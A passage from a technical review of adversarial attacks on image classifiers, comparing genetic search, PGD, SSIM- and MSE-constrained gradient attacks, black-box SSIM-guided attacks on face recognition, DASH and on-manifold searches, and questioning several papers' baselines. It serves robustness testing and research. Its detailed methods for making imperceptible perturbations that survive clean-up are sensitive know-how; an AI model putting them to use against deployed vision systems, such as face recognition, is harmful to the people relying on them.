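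Huang and colleagues used no human raters. They judged for themselves that the examples they display were almost indistinguishable from the originals, and otherwise relied on FID. *GreedyPixel* (2025) shows that a small user study is feasible. Its participants judged the changes invisible in 32 of 50 CIFAR-10 images altered by AutoAttack, but in none of 50 altered by BruSLe, an attack that changes relatively few pixels.

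### Comparison with other ways of searching

The main comparison is with PGD and coverage-guided testing, which alters images to activate more of a network's neurons. PGD took ten steps of 2/255, and all three methods had the same radius. The table shows their results on randomly chosen seeds, so seed selection doesn't affect the comparison.

| Dataset | FID, PGD | FID, coverage-guided | FID, genetic | Loss, PGD | Loss, genetic |
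|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.094 | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.938 | 3.771 | 0.119 | 29.2 | 5.2 |
| SVHN | 106.6 | 101.0 | 91.4 | 6.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1 | 87.9 | 62.6 | 46.1 | 32.3 |
| CelebA | 88.4 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 46.5 | 16.0 |

The genetic search had the best FID on every dataset. The quality term seems to explain most of this advantage, since the genetic search with prediction loss alone scored 96.4 on CIFAR-10, almost the same as PGD. Coverage-guided testing rarely fooled the models, with reported success rates of 15% on CIFAR-10 and 1.4% on SVHN. On the same two datasets, the genetic search reached 100% and 84%, and PGD reached 100% and 95%.

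PGD is a weak baseline for image quality because it doesn't try to minimise the change. It keeps increasing the loss until its steps run out, using as much of the allowed perturbation ball as it can. A simple control would be to shrink each PGD perturbation towards the seed until the image barely fools the model. Ten steps of binary search, each using one model call, would find the right size to within a thousandth of the original perturbation. Attacks that minimise L2 distance directly, such as Carlini and Wagner's, would be even stronger baselines. Huang and colleagues report neither comparison, so their results show that the quality term improves on an attack without one, but not that a genetic algorithm is a good way to apply it.

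Judging by the losses, the genetic search could have produced even closer images. If the reported values are differences between logits, the average of 32 on CIFAR-10 means that the model assigned the wrong label about 100 trillion times the probability of the true one. The search could have given up nearly all of that margin and still caused a misclassification. It had much less margin to give up on MNIST, where the average was 1.1. The same weight of 1 therefore balanced margin against closeness very differently on each dataset, and a tester should tune it for each one.

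On SVHN, the adversarial examples from chosen seeds had an average L-infinity distance of 0.029, just under the cap of 0.03. On MNIST, the average was 0.076, with a cap of 0.1. At least one pixel value in a typical SVHN example had therefore changed by nearly the maximum. The MSE could still be low, because it depends on all the values, but Huang and colleagues don't tabulate the final MSE, PSNR or SSIM, so readers can't tell how much the search improved the metric that guided it.

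PGD was much faster than the genetic search. On random CIFAR-10 seeds, it took an average of 9 seconds, against 352 for the genetic search and 6,678 for coverage-guided testing. On MNIST, the times were 0.04, 74 and 249 seconds respectively. PGD is faster because it uses the model's gradients, which the genetic search does not, so someone with white-box access would need a good reason to choose the genetic search.

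Huang and colleagues also compared their full method, including seed selection, with two others that take the data distribution into account. One, which they call OODA, follows gradients and then uses an autoencoder to discard improbable images. The other, FODA, mentioned earlier, draws new images without regard to their distance from the seed. The table gives the results for the two datasets they used, counting an image as valid if it passes OODA's own test.

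| Dataset | Method | Valid images | Average L-infinity distance | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | OODA | 22.5% | 0.917 | 3.463 |
| MNIST | FODA | 98.5% | 0.558 | 0.158 |
| MNIST | Genetic | 99.3% | 0.076 | 0.042 |
| SVHN | OODA | 11.3% | 0.811 | 125.1 |
| SVHN | FODA | 100% | 0.252 | 111.7 |
| SVHN | Genetic | 100% | 0.029 | 91.1 |

The distances are smaller because of the cap, which the other two methods lack. The validity scores barely distinguish FODA from the genetic search, because both pass nearly every time. FODA's images already come from an autoencoder, and the genetic search's images are close to seeds from dense regions. Using such seeds leaves rare but valid inputs untested, an objection that *DistXplore* (2023) raises against distribution-aware testing in general.

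### Models trained to resist attack

On adversarially trained models, the full method appears to beat much stronger attacks. The table shows the share of seeds around which each method found an adversarial example.

| Dataset | PGD | AutoAttack | Genetic, chosen seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4% | 4.9% | 36.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20.1% | 26.8% | 90.3% |
| SVHN | 50.7% | 50.5% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.5% | 41.9% | 86.5% |
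| CelebA | 37.2% | 40.5% | 96.8% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training affects their method less than other attacks. But their method searched around seeds they had chosen for weakness, which were between three and nine times as dense under the global distribution as random seeds. The other attacks apparently used random seeds, since PGD's success rate on normally trained MNIST models is 42.2% in this comparison, exactly its earlier figure for random seeds.

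The difference may therefore come mostly or entirely from the seeds. On ordinary MNIST models with random seeds, PGD succeeded twice as often as the genetic search, so it would be surprising if the genetic search outperformed both PGD and AutoAttack once the models became harder to fool. Running all the attacks on the same seeds would show how much of the difference comes from the seeds.

### Retraining on the examples found

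Huang and colleagues see finding adversarial examples as a way to fix the model. Their retraining experiment, mentioned earlier for SVHN, also covered MNIST and smaller numbers of added examples. They drew 10,000 seeds from the global distribution and retrained each model for ten passes through the enlarged training data. Every image in the fresh set fooled the original models, so accuracy on it started at 0%.

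| Examples added | Method | MNIST, fresh set | MNIST, ordinary test | SVHN, fresh set | SVHN, ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Genetic | 89.7% | 98.5% | 51.2% | 93.9% |
| 500 | PGD | 46.3% | 97.6% | 46.4% | 93.3% |
| 500 | Coverage-guided | 36.7% | 98.9% | 16.2% | 94.1% |
| 5,000 | Genetic | 96.7% | 98.4% | 86.9% | 88.7% |
| 5,000 | PGD | 84.1% | 97.1% | 72.9% | 81.4% |
| 5,000 | Coverage-guided | 48.9% | 98.8% | 38.6% | 85.7% |
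| 50,000 | Genetic | 99.1% | 98.2% | 91.3% | 80.6% |
| 50,000 | PGD | 90.5% | 96.9% | 70.1% | 63.8% |
| 50,000 | Coverage-guided | 71.1% | 98.4% | 56.6% | 76.4% |

The genetic examples gave the best results on the fresh set at every size. With 50,000 examples, OODA and FODA reached only 18% and 24% on SVHN. Much of the benefit came with the smaller sets. On SVHN, going from 5,000 to 50,000 genetic examples added about four points on the fresh set but lowered ordinary accuracy by eight points. Ordinary accuracy had been 94.9% before retraining.

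The fresh set favoured models retrained on close examples, and it came from the same 10,000 seeds as the retraining examples. With 50,000 examples, the genetic search used all of those seeds, so its models had already trained on other altered versions of the test images. A fairer test would use new seeds and include examples from several kinds of attack.

Neither bias affects the results on ordinary images, where the genetic examples also did better than PGD's. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the lower prediction loss of their examples, which a model can learn to label correctly with smaller adjustments. Yet they had included prediction loss in the search partly because stronger adversarial examples might be more useful for retraining. Their explanation suggests that a lower loss may be better for retraining, but they did not test this by retraining on genetic examples with different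 losses.

The fresh set was also fixed before retraining, so a model that labels all of it correctly may still make new mistakes elsewhere in the same balls. PGD examples might prepare a model better for a new attack, since they cover the high-loss parts of the ball that the genetic search avoids. Testing this would require running a new search against each retrained model.

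## Searching with gradients under a quality limit

A tester with white-box access can search with gradients instead of a genetic algorithm. MSE, PSNR and SSIM have gradients, just as the model's loss does, so the search can use the gradients of the loss and the quality metric together.

One of the best-known gradient attacks already minimises MSE. Carlini and Wagner's attack, as *ARMOR* (2026) writes it out, solves this problem:

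minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c × (attack loss) while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1

Here δ is the perturbation, and the attack loss falls as the model approaches a mistake. The first term is the squared L2 distance, which equals n times the MSE. Once the model is wrong by a chosen margin, the attack loss is zero and the search only reduces the distance.

This attack uses a penalty, one of three ways to include a quality metric in a gradient search. The table shows all three with SSIM as the metric.

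| Approach | What the search does | What the tester must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Raises the prediction loss while SSIM stays at or above a set value | A way to bring an image back inside the limit |
| Penalty | Raises the prediction loss minus a weight times (1 − SSIM) | The weight |
| Adaptive penalty | The same, but the weight rises while SSIM is below the limit | The limit and a rule for changing the weight |

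### Limiting MSE

A hard limit on MSE or PSNR is easy to enforce. For a CIFAR-10 image, a PSNR of at least 40 dB means an L2 distance of at most 0.55. If a step of PGD leaves the image 0.80 from the original, the tester multiplies every pixel difference by 0.69 to meet the limit. Shrinking the perturbation can't push a pixel past its individual cap or outside the range from 0 to 1, so the tester can apply those limits first.

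The penalty is harder to use because someone has to choose the weight c. If c is too small, the search stays near the seed, as it does in the genetic search when α is large, and if c is too large, the image is distorted more than necessary. People usually deal with this by repeating the whole search with different weights, which multiplies the computation.

Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with nine weights per image and up to 1,000 steps per weight. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the attack fooled an ordinary network every time, at a median L2 distance of 0.10, or a PSNR of about 55 dB. Fooling an adversarially trained network required a median distance of 0.70, or about 38 dB.

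On one adversarially trained MNIST network, the same attack succeeded on only 2.6% of images, even with 10,000 steps per weight. Rony and colleagues' own attack fooled that network on every image, at a median distance of 1.26. A low success rate can mean that the penalty search failed, so a tester should try a second method before concluding that the model is robust.

### Why SSIM is harder to limit

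Under an L2 limit, a simple formula gives the nearest permitted image to any image that exceeds the limit. An SSIM limit has no such formula, and the set of images above a given SSIM need not be convex, so a straight line between two permitted images may pass through images whose SSIM is too low.

Many attacks replace the quality limit with a penalty. *ARMOR++* (2026) states a minimum SSIM as a strict condition but enforces it only through a penalty, because SSIM is nonlinear. An image can then fall below the minimum and still get the best total score, so the tester has to check the SSIM of every returned image.

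A fixed penalty may also be too weak. *MS-GAGA* (2025) adds 0.3 × (1 − SSIM) to the loss of a PGD-type attack. At that weight, raising SSIM from 0.90 to 0.95 improves the total loss by only 0.015, which a slight change in the misclassification loss can outweigh. Standard PGD also uses only the sign of the gradient, so a weak penalty doesn't change the update for most pixels. If the penalty is too weak, the attack's SSIM will be almost the same with and without it.

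One crude way to enforce the limit exactly is to shrink the perturbation until the image meets it. This works for any perturbation because SSIM is 1 at the seed and changes continuously. A few rounds of bisection find a suitable size without calling the model. But the result is usually not the best permitted image, and the model may classify it correctly again.

Hameed and György make the limit easier to handle by splitting SSIM into a luminance factor and a detail factor, which covers contrast and pattern, and setting a separate minimum for each, ζ₁ and ζ₂. They also require that the two images' patterns not be clearly opposed, with one light where the other is dark. Under this condition, each minimum defines a convex set.

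If both factors meet their minimums, their product is at least ζ₁ × ζ₂, so two minimums of 0.99 guarantee an SSIM of at least 0.98. But the split also rejects some acceptable images. Two minimums of 0.975 guarantee an SSIM of at least 0.95, yet an image with perfect brightness and a detail factor of 0.96 fails even though its SSIM is 0.96.

### A hard limit with a formula

Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021), in *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, use the same split to impose a hard limit. In an MNIST example, they found that the limit on detail affected the result about 145 times as much as the limit on brightness. They therefore keep the mean brightness μ fixed and limit only the detail factor. Rearranging that limit shows that the permitted images form a ball:

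average of [ (x′ᵢ − μ) − (xᵢ − μ)/ζ ]² ≤ (1/ζ² − 1) σ² + (1/ζ − 1) C₂

Here ζ is the minimum detail factor and σ² is the variance of the seed. The centre of the ball is the seed with its contrast slightly increased. When ζ is 0.95, the radius is about 0.066 per pixel for a picture of only the gravel in the earlier example, and 0.008 for one of only sky.

The search then works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's loss.
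2. Go from the centre of the ball to its surface in the direction of the gradient.
3. Stop if the model's label has changed. Otherwise, return to step 1 from the new image.

The printed procedure has two problems. Its formula for the radius has 1/ζ² where the derivation gives 1/ζ² − 1. With the printed version, even a minimum of 1, which should permit only the seed, would allow changes as large as the seed's contrast. The procedure also replaces the seed with the altered image after each round, so the limit applies to each round and not to the total change. A tester should keep the ball centred on the original seed and compute the final SSIM against it.

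The formula treats the whole image as one window. It allows larger perturbations in high-contrast images than in flat ones, but within an image the same limit covers textured areas, such as gravel, and smooth areas, such as sky. It is therefore closer to an L2 limit than to the usual windowed SSIM.

Pochimireddy and colleagues also used general-purpose optimisation software to solve the problem under the quality limit, but it was too slow for ImageNet. On some images it stopped before reaching an accurate solution. When this happened, the software's log showed a large error estimate and the adversarial examples had unusually low SSIM.

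The table compares the formula with the best competing attack at about the same average quality. The competing attacks took single or repeated gradient steps with L2 or L-infinity limits.

| Dataset | Matched SSIM | Formula | Best competitor | Matched PSNR | Formula | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.85 | 99.5% | 30.0% | 25 dB | 99.5% | 48.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 100% | 84.7% | 57 dB | 100% | 41.6% |
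| ImageNet | 0.998 | 100% | 97.6% | 65 dB | 100% | 74.5% |

The search optimised the detail factor, while PSNR was only measured. The large lead at equal PSNR is suspicious, because PSNR depends only on L2 distance and a well-tuned L2 attack should be hard to beat on that measure. The comparison left out Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimises L2 distance. The formula's search also stops as soon as the label changes, which keeps its perturbations small.

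Pochimireddy and colleagues also report that their perturbations fall mainly on the parts that matter most to the classifier. On ImageNet, their method noticeably lowered local SSIM at 4.5% of pixels, compared with about 30% for PGD with an L2 limit. But that PGD attack had a radius of 5.0, about fifty times the median distance at which Rony and colleagues fooled an ordinary ImageNet network. Much of the difference may come from PGD using a larger perturbation than it needed.

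### Adaptive penalties

Hameed and György let the search adjust the weights of the penalties. It starts from the seed with all weights at zero and repeats three steps:

1. Change the image to lower the sum of the attack loss and the weighted penalties, then clip pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Raise the weight of each limit that the image breaks, by more if it breaks the limit badly.
3. Lower the weight of each limit that the image meets, but never below zero.

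The SSIM attack was tested on an MNIST network trained against PGD at a radius of 0.3. PGD at that radius fooled the network on 7% of test images, while the SSIM attack fooled it on almost all of them. Most of this difference is probably because PGD could change each pixel by at most 0.3, while the SSIM attack had no such cap and could turn black pixels white.

The elastic net attack is the fairer comparison. It also has no cap, and it penalises a mixture of L2 distance and the sum of all pixel changes. It succeeded on every image, but its worst examples were unrecognisable. In one case, it altered a "3" by an L2 distance of about 2.7, which nearly destroyed the digit and gave an SSIM of 0.39. An SSIM attack that started from this result ended at about the same L2 distance from the original, but its image had an SSIM of 0.58 and was still easy to read.

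The SSIM attacks kept SSIM above 0.5 even in their worst cases, and more than 80% of their MNIST examples reached 0.8. Above 0.8, the elastic net attack did somewhat better than the SSIM attack that started from the seed, but the SSIM attack that started from the elastic net result remained the best of the three.

Hameed and György attacked three adversarially trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The SSIM attack fooled all three networks on every image when they set no minimum for the final SSIM. The strongest defence was feature scattering, which alters training images according to the network's internal features and had kept 59.6% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Against this network, the SSIM attack's success rate was 10% higher than the elastic net attack's when success required an SSIM of at least 0.8, and 20% higher at 0.9.

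Hameed and György set both minimums to 0.99, yet 0.65% of the successful images against feature scattering had an SSIM below 0.7. Either the search failed to meet its limits, or it applied them to the whole image while the reported SSIM came from small windows. Their procedure also returns the image from the last step without checking it against the limits. Even meeting a high limit doesn't make changes invisible, since Hameed and György could still see alterations in images with an SSIM of at least 0.95.

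A simpler option is to keep the best image found during the search. Hameed and György ran PGD for 20 steps and chose the successful image with the highest SSIM instead of the last one. When they required an SSIM of 0.8, this raised the success rate by 6 to 11%. This method needs no weight and no change to the attack, so it is a sensible baseline for more elaborate methods.

Rony and colleagues put the adaptive weight on misclassification. Their search minimises 1 − SSIM, or another distance, and the weight rises while the model still classifies the image correctly. Once the model misclassifies it, the weight falls, shifting the search towards quality. Every ten steps, the penalty becomes steeper if the search has found no adversarial example and made little progress. At the end, the search returns the closest misclassified image from any step.

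This type of method, called an augmented Lagrangian, can become unstable. In an MNIST example that minimised L2 distance, the weight repeatedly spiked and pushed the image far from the seed. Rony and colleagues smoothed the weight by mixing 90% of its old value with 10% of the new one, which reduced the final distance from 2.13 to 1.71. A tester can detect the problem by plotting the weight and the distance at each step.

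With SSIM as the distance, the attack fooled every network on every image. The table gives the median of 1 − SSIM.

| Dataset | Network | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.00004 | 0.00001 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained against L-infinity attacks | 0.00075 | 0.00028 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained against L2 attacks | 0.00041 | 0.00020 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.0000044 | 0.0000005 |
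| ImageNet | Trained against L-infinity attacks | 0.000087 | 0.000028 |
| ImageNet | Trained against L2 attacks | 0.00016 | 0.000056 |

Even the largest median corresponds to an SSIM above 0.999, so a limit of 0.95 would have excluded few or none of these images. But the search optimised SSIM, which was also the only quality score reported for them. The search may have found changes that barely affect SSIM, such as noise at the borders of a small image. Measuring the MSE of the same images would show whether it had.

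Errors in a metric's code can make a search method seem worse than it is. Rony and colleagues compared their attack with PerC-AL, which minimises a standard measure of colour difference. PerC-AL's median distance on CIFAR-10 was 2.72, against 0.78 for theirs. They traced the gap to errors in PerC-AL's code, which gave wrong values and gradients for the colour measure. A tester can catch such errors by changing one pixel slightly and checking that the metric changes as its gradient predicts.

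### Using SSIM's gradient without the model's

SSIM depends only on the seed and the altered image, so its gradient is available even in a black-box search. In *Perceptual quality-preserving black-box attack against deep learning image classifiers*, Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues (2019) use it to place noise where it lowers SSIM least:

1. Compute how strongly each pixel affects SSIM, and keep the 66% with the weakest effect.
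2. Choose 20 of these at random and prepare two versions of the image, one with the chosen pixels changed by one brightness step and one with the opposite changes.
3. Submit both versions to the model and keep the one that brings it closer to the target label. If neither does, choose new pixels. After 20 failed attempts, accept a change anyway.
4. Repeat until the model gives the target label with enough confidence, or stop and record a failure if SSIM drops below 0.95.

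The first choice of pixels is effectively random, because SSIM is at its maximum at the seed, where its gradient is zero. After that, the method favours edges and textures, where noise lowers SSIM less. Gragnaniello and colleagues note that classifiers also rely heavily on these areas.

On CIFAR-10, the task was to make an ordinary network give its least likely label with at least 90% confidence. The method succeeded on 98.6% of images with an average of 1,593 model calls. A sped-up gradient-estimating attack succeeded on 95.8% with 5,467 calls. The SSIM-guided images had a higher average SSIM, 0.989 against 0.985, but a lower PSNR, 39.8 dB against 40.8 dB.

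A test on a face-recognition system shows the same trade-off more clearly. The table gives the results for different shares of pixels that the attack may choose from.

| Eligible pixels | Success | Model calls | SSIM | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% with the weakest effect on SSIM | 98.0% | 18,348 | 0.981 | 37.7 dB |
| 66% with the weakest effect on SSIM | 94.2% | 13,265 | 0.976 | 38.6 dB |
| All | 72.0% | 10,636 | 0.968 | 39.4 dB |

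Stronger guidance raised SSIM and lowered PSNR. The attack concentrates its changes on fewer pixels, which increases the squared error there. The averages include only successful attacks, so the three rows are based on somewhat different sets of images.

Guidance also raised the success rate, partly because any image with an SSIM below 0.95 counted as a failure. In the main face-recognition test, the method succeeded on 95.8% of images, compared with 84.6% for a white-box attack that didn't account for SSIM. When Gragnaniello and colleagues replaced the SSIM limit with a minimum PSNR of 30 dB, both attacks reached 100%, so the white-box attack's earlier failures were due to the SSIM limit rather than the system's resistance.

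### DASH: combining attacks under a joint loss

More recent work reuses existing attacks instead of designing a new one around a metric. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, run ten gradient attacks on the same image, including PGD and Carlini and Wagner's, and average the ten results pixel by pixel. The average becomes the starting image for a second round, and that result for a third. The weights in each average are learned by minimising:

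1.3 × (score for the true label) + 1.0 × (1 − SSIM)

This is a fixed penalty, but the search adjusts the mixture of attacks rather than the pixels. SSIM is the only quality metric in the loss, though Nafi and colleagues also measured FID and LPIPS, a distance between network features.

The tests of DASH used adversarially trained networks and 1,000 images per dataset. The table compares DASH with a carefully tuned version of Carlini and Wagner's attack and gives the range over three networks for each dataset. The second success rate is an average that includes tests where JPEG compression or other software cleaned up the image before classification.

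| Dataset | Attack | Success, no clean-up | Success, average | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 97.3–99.8% | 74.8–78.7% | 0.953–0.954 | 0.021 | 51.4–55.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | DASH | 97.6–99.8% | 97.2–99.6% | 0.929–0.939 | 0.013–0.016 | 49.2–52.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 83.6–84.2% | 0.944–0.949 | 0.012–0.016 | 27.5–32.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | DASH | 100% | 99.2–99.8% | 0.944–0.951 | 0.013–0.014 | 39.6–41.6 |

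On one ImageNet network, DASH had an average success rate of 97.0% and an SSIM of 0.965, compared with 85.0% and 0.978 for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

Without clean-up, Carlini and Wagner's older attack was about as successful as DASH. It also had the better SSIM on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even though it optimised only L2 distance and DASH optimised SSIM. DASH's clear advantage is that its images still fool the model after clean-up. Nafi and colleagues explain that Carlini and Wagner's attack stops pushing the prediction away from the true label once the model is wrong, whereas DASH keeps lowering the true label's score. In DASH's loss function, a 0.10 reduction in that score offsets a 0.13 drop in SSIM.

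The older attack has a margin setting that can push adversarial examples further past the decision boundary. Nafi and colleagues tried several configurations but don't say whether they varied the margin, so the attack's poor results after clean-up may be partly avoidable.

Adding a second round to DASH raised its average success on one CIFAR-100 network from 51.9% to 99.5%, while SSIM fell from 0.985 to 0.946. Nafi and colleagues suggest that the extra round helps the search escape poor solutions. But each later round starts from an image that has already been altered. If the attacks apply their cap of 7/255 to that image instead of the seed, three rounds could change a pixel by 21/255 or more. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the larger perturbation.

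### Penalising the largest pixel change

*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that improves quality scores without optimising any of them. It applies to transfer attacks, which find adversarial examples for one network and then try them on others. Strong transfer attacks tend to change many pixels by the maximum allowed amount, which leaves visible speckles and rings around edges. The method therefore adds a penalty on the largest pixel change, the L-infinity distance, while keeping the usual hard cap.

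Following the gradient of this penalty directly would affect only the single most altered pixel value. The method instead keeps a second list of numbers, one correction for each pixel value, and updates both lists in turn. This is the primal-dual part:

1. Move the perturbation in the direction chosen by the existing attack, minus the corrections, and clip it to the ball.
2. Increase each correction in proportion to the perturbation at that pixel value.
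3. Shrink the corrections until their absolute values add up to no more than the penalty weight λ. The smallest corrections disappear first, so the rest push back mainly where the perturbation has been largest.

Dai and colleagues added this to seven attacks and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with a cap of 16/255. The table shows results for four of the seven attacks before and after the change. MI-FGSM adds momentum to the gradient steps, and MDCSMEF and OPS are stronger recent attacks. MS-SSIM is the multi-scale version of SSIM.

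| Attack | Success | PSNR | MS-SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% → 32.3% | 28.6 → 30.6 dB | 0.953 → 0.966 | 0.155 → 0.128 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9% → 44.2% | 26.9 → 29.5 dB | 0.923 → 0.953 | 0.289 → 0.198 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.2% → 83.0% | 28.1 → 28.6 dB | 0.933 → 0.939 | 0.214 → 0.199 |
| OPS | 96.1% → 95.7% | 26.2 → 27.0 dB | 0.879 → 0.897 | 0.293 → 0.257 |

None of these quality scores was in the loss, so their improvement is better evidence than a rise in an optimised metric. But the images are still heavily altered. A cap of 16/255 guarantees a PSNR of at least about 24.0 dB, and the best result in the table is only about 6.6 dB higher.

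Each success rate is an average over eight networks, including the one the attack used to find the examples. If PGD fooled that network every time, its success rate on the other seven was only about 22%.

The largest pixel change usually stayed at the cap even with the penalty. Dai and colleagues think that fewer pixel values reached it, which would explain the better scores. When they penalised L2 distance instead, MI-FGSM's PSNR was 28.4 dB rather than 29.5 dB, at nearly the same success rate. This is surprising because PSNR depends only on L2 distance. The L2 penalty may have needed a different weight.

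As with other fixed penalties, the weight needs tuning for each attack. A moderate weight improved quality while barely lowering the success rate, but a very large one shrank the perturbation so much that the success rate collapsed.

Reducing the cap would also improve quality, so Dai and colleagues ran attacks with caps from 2/255 to 32/255 and compared them at equal success rates. Over most of that range, the penalty gave better quality than a smaller cap. At the same success rate, stronger attacks also produced cleaner images than weaker ones because they needed smaller perturbations. At a shared cap of 16/255, weaker attacks often produced cleaner images, and PGD looked good largely because it rarely fooled the other networks.

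## Checking whether the result lies on the data manifold

Gradient and genetic searches can keep an altered image close to its seed, but this closeness makes it a plausible real image only if the closest adversarial examples lie on or near the data manifold. They often don't, and an example where each image has two pixel values instead of thousands shows why.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each image has two values, x and y, and every real image lies on the horizontal axis, where y = 0. The seed is at the origin, and the true label is the same everywhere near it. The model's decision boundary is the line x + 10y = 1, and the model gives the right label below this line and a wrong one above it.

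| Nearest adversarial point | Position (x, y) | Distance from seed | Distance from the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | (0.0099, 0.0990) | 0.0995 | 0.0990 |
| On the axis | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

A search that minimises MSE picks the point 0.0995 away, because its MSE is 101 times lower than that of the on-axis point. Nearly all of that move is off the axis, where no real image lies. The Gaussian that MSE implies also gives this point the higher density. With a norm ball of radius 0.5, the search could not find the on-axis point, whatever weight it gave to closeness. SSIM weights some directions more than others, but based on the seed's texture, not on whether a change follows the manifold.

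Real data don't determine how the model treats y. The boundaries x + 10y = 1 and x = 1 give every point on the axis the same label, so they have the same test accuracy. With the vertical boundary x = 1, the nearest adversarial point would be on the axis. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022) states the general rule that if the boundary is perpendicular to the manifold, a search straight off the manifold will rarely succeed.

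A steep tilt isn't necessary when there are thousands of pixel values. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that every extra dimension off the manifold adds another direction for perturbations. Suppose 26 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 directions run along the manifold and the model is equally sensitive to all 3,072. The nearest adversarial point on the manifold is then about 11 times (√(3,072/26)) as far away as the nearest one overall. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) cites two theoretical papers that also link vulnerability to the gap between the manifold's dimension and that of the pixel space.

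### Experiments with a known manifold

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used artificial data whose manifold they knew exactly. Each data point lay on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A network was trained to classify points by which sphere they were on. After training on 50 million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones.

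They then ran a version of PGD that rescaled the point to its original length after every step. This kept the point on its sphere, so its true label stayed the same. The search still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. So an adversarial example can be on the manifold and close to its seed, even when random testing finds no errors.

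Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any model of this dataset. The average distance to the nearest error on the inner sphere can be at most about

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that is 99% accurate in 500 dimensions must have errors within about 0.10 of a typical point. With one error in ten million, the limit rises only to about 0.23.

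This probably doesn't carry over to photographs. A sphere in 500 dimensions has 499 directions along its surface and only one leading off it, while most directions from a photograph lead off the data manifold. When Gilmer and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions below 100, their search found no errors on the spheres.

Stutz and colleagues built a known manifold that looks more like real data by using a program to shift, shear, scale and rotate the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. They attacked a classifier of these letters with PGD at a radius of 0.3. For each adversarial example, they searched for the closest image the program could produce with the same font and letter. This was almost always the original image, so the distance to the manifold was about as large as the whole perturbation. The perturbation therefore left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

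Random noise would move an image off the manifold in much the same way. With the font and letter fixed, only six numbers control the image, so at most six of the 784 directions in pixel space run along the manifold. The off-manifold part of a random perturbation would have more than 99% of the perturbation's length. The experiment shows that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but not that they leave it more than noise does.

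Stutz and colleagues also searched on the manifold, by changing the six numbers instead of the pixels. They found adversarial examples there too, though with more difficulty. As they increased the training set from 250 images to 40,000, the success rate of the on-manifold search fell along with the test error, while that of ordinary PGD hardly changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are essentially the same mistakes that a model makes on ordinary new images. A reliability tester wants to find those mistakes, but in the two-dimensional example a search for the lowest MSE misses them.

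### Experiments with real images

Nobody has a formula for the manifold of photographs, so experiments on photographs rely on an estimate of it. Koulakis and Seibold (2026) write in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* that the geometry of real datasets can only be estimated coarsely. They cite a theorem that when a d-dimensional manifold is estimated from n slightly noisy samples, the largest error of the best possible method shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(2 + d)). At that rate, halving the error for a 20-dimensional manifold takes about 2,000 times as many images.

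Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, estimated the manifold with an autoencoder that compresses each image to k numbers. Their model holds that training first draws the decision boundary close to the manifold and then makes shallow dents in it around the training images. To compare adversarial examples on and off the manifold, they proceeded as follows:

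1. Compress the seed to k numbers and rebuild it.
2. Change each of the k numbers slightly, one at a time, and rebuild the image again. The difference each change makes to the picture gives one direction along the manifold.
3. Treat these k directions as a flat sheet passing through the seed.
4. Run PGD with L2 distance. For an on-manifold search, remove the part of every gradient that leads off the sheet. For an off-manifold search, remove the part that runs along it.

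The table gives the average distance of the resulting adversarial examples from their seeds, as a multiple of the distance that unrestricted PGD needed. The last two columns give a separate measurement, the length of a perturbation divided by the length of its component along the data manifold. A higher ratio means the perturbation is closer to perpendicular to the manifold.

| Dataset | Directions on the sheet | Off-manifold distance | On-manifold distance | Length ratio, PGD | Length ratio, random noise |
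|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 1.03 | 3.64 | 3.68 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 1.01 | 6.23 | 5.59 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 1.02 | 5.70 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the average distance from the seeds was 0.305 for off-manifold examples and 1.87 for on-manifold ones. Keeping the search off the manifold barely lengthened the perturbation, while confining it to the manifold made the perturbation several times longer.

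The two-dimensional example explains these numbers well. If the boundary is straight near the seed, the on-manifold distance divided by the unrestricted distance should equal the length ratio for PGD. Both ratios are about 10 in the example, and they are close to each other in the table (3.64 and 3.68, 6.23 and 5.59, 5.70 and 5.5).

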